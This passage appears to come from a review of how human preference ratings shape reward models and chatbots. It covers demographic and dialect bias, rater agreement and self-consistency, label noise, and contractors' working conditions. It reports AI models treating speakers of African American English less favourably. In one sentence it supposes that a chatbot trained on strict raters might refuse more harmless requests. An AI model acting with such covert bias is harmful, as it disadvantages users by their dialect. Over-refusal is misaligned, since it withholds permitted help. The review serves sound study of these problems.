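Reward models can also favour one group's opinions over another's. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer, and compared them with the real answers of 60 groups.

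How closely a model matched people's opinions depended mostly on which model it was. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were a poorer match for some religious groups and people with strong political views. The order was very consistent across models for income and political party, but hardly at all for US citizenship.

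The method may have produced some of this pattern. If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, which become 50% each, it will look very close to a group that splits 55% to 45% and far from one that splits 95% to 5%. Such a model would therefore seem biased towards groups whose members disagree among themselves, and people with strong political views probably disagree with each other less than most groups do.

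A match between a reward model's opinions and a group's does not show that members of the group did the rating. A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may have picked up those opinions from its original training text. Elle collected most of the results in 2024, and the models were small by today's standards.

Elle also tested whether the models preferred stereotypes, such as assuming that a Muslim man planted a bomb when the text gave no evidence either way. The models differed a lot on this test, with one choosing the stereotyped answer for every kind of group and others showing no clear preference. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably bring its opinions closer to that group's.

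### What reaches the chatbot

Chatbots still do worse when people write to them in African American English. For *The Dialect Tax*, Elle tested models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, and found lower performance in African American English in every family. In a related test of nine smaller models, rewriting problems in the dialect lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, while random typing errors lowered it by at most slightly more than one.

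Raters can't be responsible for all of this, because Elle found that models had more trouble predicting African American English even before post-training, when no rater had judged their answers. A likely reason is that the models had seen so little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it.

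Human feedback may have affected how openly chatbots express racial bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes experiments by Hofmann and colleagues on older language models. The models tended to describe people positively when a prompt said they were African American, but much more negatively when only their dialect indicated it. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

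One explanation is that raters reject openly racist answers but don't notice when an answer is slightly less favorable to someone who writes in dialect. They usually compare two answers to the same question, so they wouldn't see how the chatbot would have treated another person. But these models also differed from earlier ones in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

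None of these studies followed labels from known raters through a reward model to a finished chatbot. Researchers could do this by training two copies of a chatbot on the same questions and answers, each with labels from a different group of raters, and comparing how the copies treat people. For now, the evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence that one step causes the next.

### When raters' backgrounds make little difference

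Groups of raters sometimes make very similar choices. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, recruited 550 raters to judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager afraid of layoffs wonders whether to admit this fear to an equally worried team. For each dilemma, ten raters chose the better of two actions. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that showed a particular trait, such as empathy.

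| Trait shown by the chosen action | England | US | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

The differences are small, but each figure is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, which could hide larger disagreements. Suppose younger raters choose the empathetic action in 60% of dilemmas about work and 30% of those about family, while older raters do the reverse. If there are equally many of each kind, both groups average 45% despite their strong disagreement. The published figures also don't break the results down by race, religion or politics, and most raters were from the US and the UK.

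The study is still good evidence that age, gender and nationality matter little for some kinds of judgment. It also found that when raters were evenly divided over a dilemma, a chatbot usually gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Models from ten different companies and developers also agreed with one another far more than people did. Half the raters would have given different advice, so a person's view can be left out whatever demographic group they belong to.

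Other research suggests that the importance of raters' backgrounds depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of ratings. Age was a strong predictor in a set of toxicity ratings from more than 17,000 people. Demographics predicted little in a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people.

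*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of this research, describes similar differences. A rater's background seems to matter more for socially charged questions, such as whether a comment is hateful. It doesn't consistently explain disagreements about whether two words have similar meanings or whether a sentence is positive. Even on charged questions, giving a model information about raters' backgrounds sometimes improves its predictions very little.

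### How a real difference can predict so little

One group of raters can be harsher on average than another even if knowing a rater's group says little about that person's answers. Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger raters, and 55% of the older raters and 45% of the younger ones would call a certain post offensive. You would guess a rater's answer correctly half the time without knowing their age, and 55% of the time if you knew it. Age would account for only 1% of the variation in the answers.

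The same difference could determine what a classifier learns, because majority votes magnify it. A majority of 101 older raters would call the post offensive about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% for a majority of 101 younger raters. With panels of five, the figures would be 59% and 41%.

So who does the rating can matter even when predictions about individuals are poor. But an average difference doesn't justify treating one older rater as a spokesperson for older people, since nearly half the older raters in the example disagree with their group's majority. Xu and Jurgens warn against this mistake, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy.

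Raters' values may predict their labels better than their demographics do. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) treats age and ethnicity as rough stand-ins for the values behind a judgment. This view fits the finding that politics predicted ratings of African American English when race didn't. One of the paper's methods groups labels by the reasons raters gave for them, which only works if someone has recorded those reasons or can guess them reliably.

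### Is the fault in the rater, the instructions or the pool?

A company might discover that its reward model gives good answers lower scores when they are written in a dialect. If the ratings are the cause, there are at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Problem | What goes wrong | How to test for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters | Some people judge equally good answers differently because of the dialect | Show the same people matching answers in both dialects | Train these raters, or give their ratings less weight |
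| Biased instructions | The rules tell everyone to reward "correct" English | Give similar raters different rules | Rewrite the rules |
| An unrepresentative pool | Raters judge honestly, but few of them know the dialect | Ask a different pool to rate the same answers under the same rules | Recruit more widely, or adjust the weights |

Hiring different people wouldn't help much if the instructions were at fault, since careful raters would go on applying them.

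The toxicity experiment shows how much the wording of a question can matter. When the crowdworkers saw only the text, they said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, but the same people said that only 26.9% of the same tweets offended them personally. A company that asked the first question would get many more "offensive" labels, even if none of its raters were prejudiced.

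These problems can occur together. A vague instruction leaves more room for prejudice, and raters who don't know a dialect may rely on stereotypes about its speakers. A company might get better labels by explaining the dialect in its instructions and recruiting people who use it.

### What missing records hide

Outsiders can discover some biases without knowing anything about the raters. Sap and colleagues found the link between dialect and toxicity labels using only the tweets and their labels, and anyone who can run a reward model can test it for bias with matching answers. But outsiders usually can't work out why a bias arose.

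If a dataset doesn't show which labels came from the same person, nobody can tell whether a disparity between groups comes mostly from a few harsh raters or from nearly all of them. Giving each rater a code number would solve this. It would also show whether raters contradict themselves, which is a separate problem from bias.

To find out whether groups of raters disagree, researchers need some information about raters' backgrounds, not just their code numbers, and they need people from different groups to rate the same answers. If older raters saw mostly political questions and younger raters saw mostly cooking questions, a difference in their ratings might come from the questions rather than from age. Researchers also need to know which instructions each rater received, or they could mistake the effect of a change in instructions for a difference between people.

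Few public datasets include much information about their raters. Xu and Jurgens cite an earlier review which found that only a few of the datasets with individual raters' labels described the raters, although researchers have released more such datasets since. Even the people who order the labels may not know who produced them. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had commissioned work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many relied on untested assumptions about the workers' identities and abilities, and chose them with improvised screening tests.

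Better records could put raters' privacy at risk. A dataset that gives someone's age, religion, occupation and home town might identify them even without a name. A company could avoid this by keeping the details private and publishing only comparisons between large groups, but small minorities would then be the hardest to check.

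## Tests of whether raters agree with themselves and each other

If each rating were linked to a rater ID, researchers could check whether raters contradict themselves, but only if a rater had answered the same question twice. Few preference datasets include such repeats, so most evidence on reliability comes from comparing different people's answers to the same question.

### What an agreement rate measures

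The agreement rate is how often two raters give the same judgment, and some of that agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot replies and each marks 10 as offensive. Both mark 3 of the replies and both pass 83, so they agree on 86. If each had picked 10 replies at random, they would have agreed on about 82.

Cohen's kappa, a common correction for luck, compares the raters' improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

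kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the raters had been choosing between two equally likely answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Two related statistics, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, work with more than two raters.

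Kappa can be misleading when nearly every judgment is the same. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was zero. A single rejection is too little evidence to tell whether they would notice the same faults.

### How often raters agree

In 2022 OpenAI reported that the raters who trained InstructGPT, whom it had chosen with a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic, which had not selected workers for agreement, found that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, kappa was about 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters and 0.26 for Anthropic's comparison.

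Agreement is not clearly higher in recent studies. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.50) than for those on the arts (0.35). Raters seem to agree even less about emotional conversations. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, the three raters agreed on the better reply 57.6% of the time on average, and one pair of raters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

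Some disagreement comes from close calls, which a system hides if it makes raters pick a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Their alpha was 0.47, but in 63% of disagreements one person had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. The researchers had left out one of the six raters for agreeing less with the others, which would have raised both alpha and kappa.

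An agreement rate also doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose two raters choose the same answer 73% of the time. All raters might prefer the same answer but choose the other one by mistake 16% of the time, or 84% of raters might firmly prefer answer A and 16% firmly prefer answer B. Both cases give the same agreement rate (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, because raters who make mistakes would repeat their own choice only 73% of the time, while raters with firm views would always repeat it.

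### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether raters agree with themselves. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal details and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices where they had called an answer "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

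These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason than most raters to know what they liked. But some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie, and with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be as low as 57% or as high as 77%. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers still trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. In 2022, Anthropic had similarly dropped comparisons in which a rater expressed the weakest available preference.

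Raters are more consistent on some questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rescored pairs after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, all the new scores were within one point of the originals. Judging similarity probably requires less weighing of values than judging which answer is better.

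With enough ratings, a group's combined judgment can also be more consistent than its members' individual judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare chatbot answers that placed advertisements differently, then repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated the preferred placements from each half. The estimates from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. However, an error that most raters share would appear in both halves, so this test would not reveal it.

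### Opinions that form when someone asks

Raters might give inconsistent answers because they have no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on sixty years of research into surveys and decision-making. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change a survey's results.

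A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, "a 90% survival rate" and "a 10% mortality rate" describe the same facts but lead people to make different choices. If someone chooses answer A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference may still be reasonable. Training on it becomes a problem if the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer appeared first.

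Raters may also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can still answer consistently. Researchers have to ask raters what they take the word to mean, or look for groups whose answers to related questions follow different patterns.

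A developer could respond to inconsistent ratings by discarding answers from raters who have no real opinion, presenting questions more carefully to those who form their preferences as they answer, and rewriting instructions that raters interpret differently. If raters hold firm but opposing views, these steps won't make them agree, and the developer has to decide whose view to follow.

### What Ghafouri and colleagues found

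Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people scored similar items consistently in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

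In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the same person had twice scored the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these pairs by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion to report | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
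| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot and could reasonably have formed another | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The rater cared about the issue but hadn't made up their mind | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 |

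PluriHarms also tested whether inconsistency affects a group's verdict. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Inconsistent raters seemed to make the group more lenient, which is worse than adding random noise.

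### How strong is this evidence?

The study shows that some people give very different scores to the same thing, but not how common this is. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical prompts and answers. In the other 71, the text differed, sometimes perhaps by enough to justify a different score. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but draws on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, and it classes 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) as inconsistent, compared with 20% in the smaller set. The rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

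The 44 exact repeats can't settle the question either, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. Forty-four inconsistent repeats would be alarming out of 50 but a minor problem out of 5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

The categories are also the researchers' own interpretations. They classed a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a real preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other small talk there. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no opinion, but may also have been distracted or found the greeting tiresome by the time they saw it again.

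The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. A single researcher judged that the two requests meant the same thing in three of those pairs. In the other four, one request was worse, such as a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. An attentive rater should score the worse request higher, and the appendix implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons were of this kind.

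The three equivalent pairs are better evidence of whether raters agree with themselves. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

This inconsistency was sometimes not visible in group averages. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so their wording affected the group as a whole. Raters may have reacted to alarming technical terms or seen a difference that the researcher missed.

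The 13-point difference is based on another measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeats. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of that person's scores. If someone considers most privacy questions harmless and a few dangerous, their scores would vary a lot within that theme. They would also be more lenient on average than someone who objects to every privacy question. The difference may therefore partly reflect how selective or strict raters are, and not only how reliable they are.

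The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and taking a majority vote. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only consistent raters, and 11 changed when they included only inconsistent ones. Together these would be 18.6% of about 150 requests, so the figure may be the sum of the two. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would probably have changed some close verdicts too.

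The PluriHarms dataset is also an indirect guide to preference data. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced it, cautions that all the raters were in the US and that they judged requests, not a chatbot's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. It could make the model worse, because consistent raters can still be wrong. If the consistent raters are also the strictest, for example, a chatbot trained only on their judgments might refuse more harmless requests.

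### Couldn't it just be carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several rival explanations for raters' inconsistencies. The simplest is inattention, which a company could solve by dismissing careless raters. They answer that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. This rules out raters who never read the answers as the cause, but not raters who read carefully for an hour and then stop.

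Identifying inconsistent raters in advance also looks difficult. Among 97 PluriHarms raters, age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency. Consistency varied gradually across the raters, without dividing them into a reliable group and an unreliable one.

Another objection is that statisticians can already model noisy raters, for example by estimating how reliable each one is. The researchers agree that such models could be extended, but argue that a single estimate of noise would mix up problems that need different treatment. A rating of "Hello" may contain no information about anyone's values, while a rating of the Kanye West answer contains some, if we know what the rater was thinking about. They also argue that errors that lean towards leniency won't average out, though the strength of this argument depends on the 13-point result.

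Checking whether raters agree with themselves need not cost much. In the researchers' example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, which costs $5,000. Having each person rate 5% of the items again adds $250 and provides 100 repeat ratings per person. A full second round would add $5,000. But repeats alone wouldn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

The researchers concede that human ratings may matter less as developers turn to other rewards, and that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference data.

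### When disagreement is worth keeping

Raters can disagree without being unreliable. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank describe how researchers first treated disagreement as noise to remove, then as information that could improve a model. Xu, Santosh and Plank want developers to go further and preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the variety of people's values.

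In an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were purely mistakes, so in more than a fifth of all examples, raters disagreed at least partly for some other reason, such as how much they valued detail or brevity.

Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend that developers release each rater's judgment, as HelpSteer2's creators eventually did, instead of only the average or the winner. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one ruling but publish the dissenting judges' opinions.

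This proposal assumes the dissenters have a view to preserve. Suppose six of ten raters find the reply about miracles offensive, and when the company asks again a week later, three from each side switch. The vote is still six to four, but most of the panel had no settled view, so publishing the first vote as evidence of diverse values would be misleading.

### Fatigue and working conditions

A rater's judgment might also depend on how they feel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. For example, someone who has spent the day reading about abuse and self-harm might start rewarding a chatbot for being soothing.

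A modest effect of strain on raters could matter. Suppose a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the two answers would otherwise be equally popular, the comforting one wins 53% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.12 higher. With a drift penalty of 0.1, ideal reinforcement learning would then raise the comforting answer's share from 50% to 77%.

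Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove this bias. They would also add less information than the same number of independent raters, because colleagues' judgments may be correlated. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters.

These numbers are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference data. Most of what is known about strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Some of them may also compare chatbot answers, but public records don't show how many.

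They therefore propose an audit. A company with rater codes and timestamps could check whether a person's choices drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many people's choices change together when a vendor changes its rules. Only the companies could test the prediction that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Outsiders could test another prediction, that chatbots are unusually comforting about loss or loneliness but not about neutral subjects. Finding this pattern would be weak evidence, though, because a company might have designed its chatbot to behave that way.

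A small study of a different task gives some reason to check whether raters pay less attention as they go on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of them gave especially long runs. They may have been paying less attention, but three people can't show how common this is, and the later batches might have contained more similar texts.

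### How reward models handle contested answers

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models predicted similar rewards whether raters agreed about a pair of answers or were divided. Models that predicted a range of scores were better at identifying the divisive answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers. Scores from reward models and AI graders matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed, or when the answers were of similar quality.

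Part of that drop is expected, since it is harder to predict the order of answers that people rate almost equally. But the result matters for training, because a reward model still gives one of two equally good answers a higher score, and reinforcement learning then favours that answer.

When a reward model disagrees with a rater, the label may be at fault. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model trained partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In 26% of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the answers separately, sided with the human in 86% of the pairs where the model had agreed with the human both before and after training on the dataset, but in only 34% of those where it had disagreed both times. Two AI systems can share a bias, but Revel and colleagues also found that ambiguous entries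 explained part of the mismatch.

Human disagreement makes it hard to know how well a reward model should do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed the rate at which raters agree. For example, if 84% of people prefer answer A, two raters chosen at random agree about 73% of the time, while a model that always chooses A matches 84% of individual ratings. The model would look more reliable than the raters, even though it never represents the 16% who disagree.

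Unreliable labels can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two kinds of reward model on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16% of labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. When half the labels were reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, even though the model's scores for the answers it picked kept rising.

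Reversed labels did the most harm when Wu concentrated them on the closest pairs, where people also seem most likely to waver. Real wavering should do less harm, because a rater who chooses at random still picks the better answer half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the affected group.

### Would accountability help?

Publishing a rater's name won't give them an opinion about a greeting if they don't have one. Asking them for a reason may not help either, because people can sincerely explain choices they never made.

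Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

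The experiment shows that a plausible reason is weak evidence of a settled preference. A forum that questioned raters long afterwards might hear confident explanations that had little to do with their original judgments. Asking for reasons before or during a judgment needs separate evidence. The experiment doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, though. People may have trusted the heading or been reluctant to complain, and some wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had actually chosen.

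Accountability should work better against other causes of inconsistency. A rater who expects questions about a score has a reason to read the answer first, and might not give 47 points to a reply that only repeats the user's words. Talking with raters could also reveal that they understand "helpful" in different ways. But raters can do little about a long shift or a form that doesn't allow ties, since the company or its vendor controls both.

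It is therefore more useful to ask the company to show how often its raters repeat their own choices, and to explain what it does with comparisons on which they change their minds. The company could also let raters record that they have no preference. Some would use that option to avoid difficult decisions, so the company would need to include some pairs with a clear winner to check that raters are still reading.

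## Reports from inside rating work

Vendors already check paid raters closely. Most of what outsiders know about those checks comes from leaked documents, interviews and worker surveys. These sources are better evidence of how some raters work than of how common any practice is, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist or answer a union's questions.

### Project Lily

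In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media revealed that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to help OpenAI improve the chatbot. The report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), draws on instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and conversations with one person who works on the prompts. The guides are good evidence of what OpenAI's contractors are supposed to do, but one worker's account can't show how closely the others follow them.

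A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT. One guide describes an excellent answer as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like, so contractors have to judge when warmth becomes flattery.

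This process records more than a choice between two answers. A checker can see from the summary if a rater misunderstood the request, and can question the critique. So some paid raters do give reasons, but to the company and not to the person who wrote the prompt.

People whose ChatGPT conversations are rated may not know it. The dashboard hides usernames but sometimes includes a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for and where they live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first filters conversations to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page after the article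 appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review conversations from users who switch on a setting.

Contractors can therefore learn a good deal about users. The users know nothing about the contractors and can't object to the ratings, because they don't know the ratings exist.

### Dismissals for using AI

A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on other OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. All three of the contractors Cox spoke to said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, must not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it.

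One of the three said that in a group of thousands, "tons" of people had been caught. That suggests the problem isn't rare, but it doesn't show how common it is. Another admitted using AI because they "needed a little boost", and shared what they presented as a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

If a contractor secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better, the company records the chatbot's preference as a person's and may then use it to train another chatbot. The company also can't tell which of its ratings came from a chatbot. A rating from an AI isn't necessarily useless, since developers often use AI graders openly, but they can choose and test those graders.

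The reviewers look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, too many dashes and unusually quick work. Under the rules in one leaked document, they must judge the overall pattern and must not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. They also must not explain their suspicions to the person they are checking: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for."

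Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. When it confirms that someone has used AI for a task, it immediately removes them from the project. In its statement, Mercor did not explain how it confirms a suspicion or whether the accused person can reply. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

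Keeping the warning signs secret helps prevent cheats from avoiding them, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 raters, 50 use AI and reviewers catch 40 of them. If the reviewers also wrongly accuse 4% of the other 950, that adds 38 honest people. Almost half of the accused would then be innocent, and they wouldn't know what evidence they had to answer. Such mistakes seem likely when reviewers treat fast work as a warning sign and many raters are under pressure to work fast.

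### Raters who give bad ratings on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately chosen the worst. The contractor wanted to sabotage the models but doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

This is one anonymous account, and the contractor may have exaggerated. It doesn't show what share of the contractor's ratings were bad, or whether many other raters do the same. It does show that a rater who doesn't care which opinions a model adopts can still have a motive to lie, since this contractor objected to the work itself.

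The contractor's doubts about the effect are more reasonable for the random choices than for the deliberately wrong ones, because deliberately wrong choices do more to weaken or reverse what a reward model learns. The doubts are also less reasonable when only one person judges each pair, as with most InstructGPT comparisons.

Companies may not know who is doing the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms such as Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI. Someone who buys an account can rate answers under another person's name, so the company may think it has a German teacher's opinion when the rater is neither German nor a teacher. Giving every account a code number wouldn't reveal this, and if several people shared an account, their disagreements would look like one person's inconsistency.

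### A union's survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the largest of these sources on US working conditions. For the report, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included content writers and moderators as well as people who rate chatbots and search results.

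Only 14% said their employer had made it completely clear how to stay in good standing. Half found the requirements somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88% of them were not paid during the suspension.

In the interviews, workers described how hard it was to challenge a decision. One lost access to Outlier for "violating community guidelines" and received what looked like an automated reply from the support team. After three months without work, the worker regained access only because a friendly manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged them without good reason.

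Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. Workers could appeal, but managers often preferred to tell them to raise their average by completing more good tasks. That may be enough to keep someone's job, but the disputed mark stays in place, and if the expert was right, the company keeps the worse judgment.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said the platform doesn't explain suspensions because it wants to stop scammers. OpenAI's projects keep quiet about suspected AI use for a similar reason. In both cases, honest workers lose the chance to explain themselves because others might exploit it.

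The union has an interest in these findings because it recruits data workers and wants companies to bargain with them. It tested the questionnaire on its own members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. Workers chose whether to respond, and those who had lost pay had more reason to do so. The 31% figure therefore doesn't have the margin of error of about seven percentage points that a random sample of 160 would give.

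The survey report also mistakenly calls 31% "nearly a quarter", and its summary says that 87% of respondents regularly got tasks they weren't trained for, while the detailed figures add up to 83%. Neither error changes the general picture, but the percentages are best treated as describing only these 160 people.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on an academic study for which Ter Hoeven and her team conducted 137 face-to-face interviews with data workers in Europe. The team likewise found that algorithms decide who gets tasks, and that workers often don't understand how. But only about 8% of the workers it classified depended completely on data work for their main income, and this group suffered most from poor conditions. In the union's survey, 45% had no other job. The figures may differ because the union reached people with more to lose from a suspension, or because the US and European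 workforces are different.

### Working against the clock

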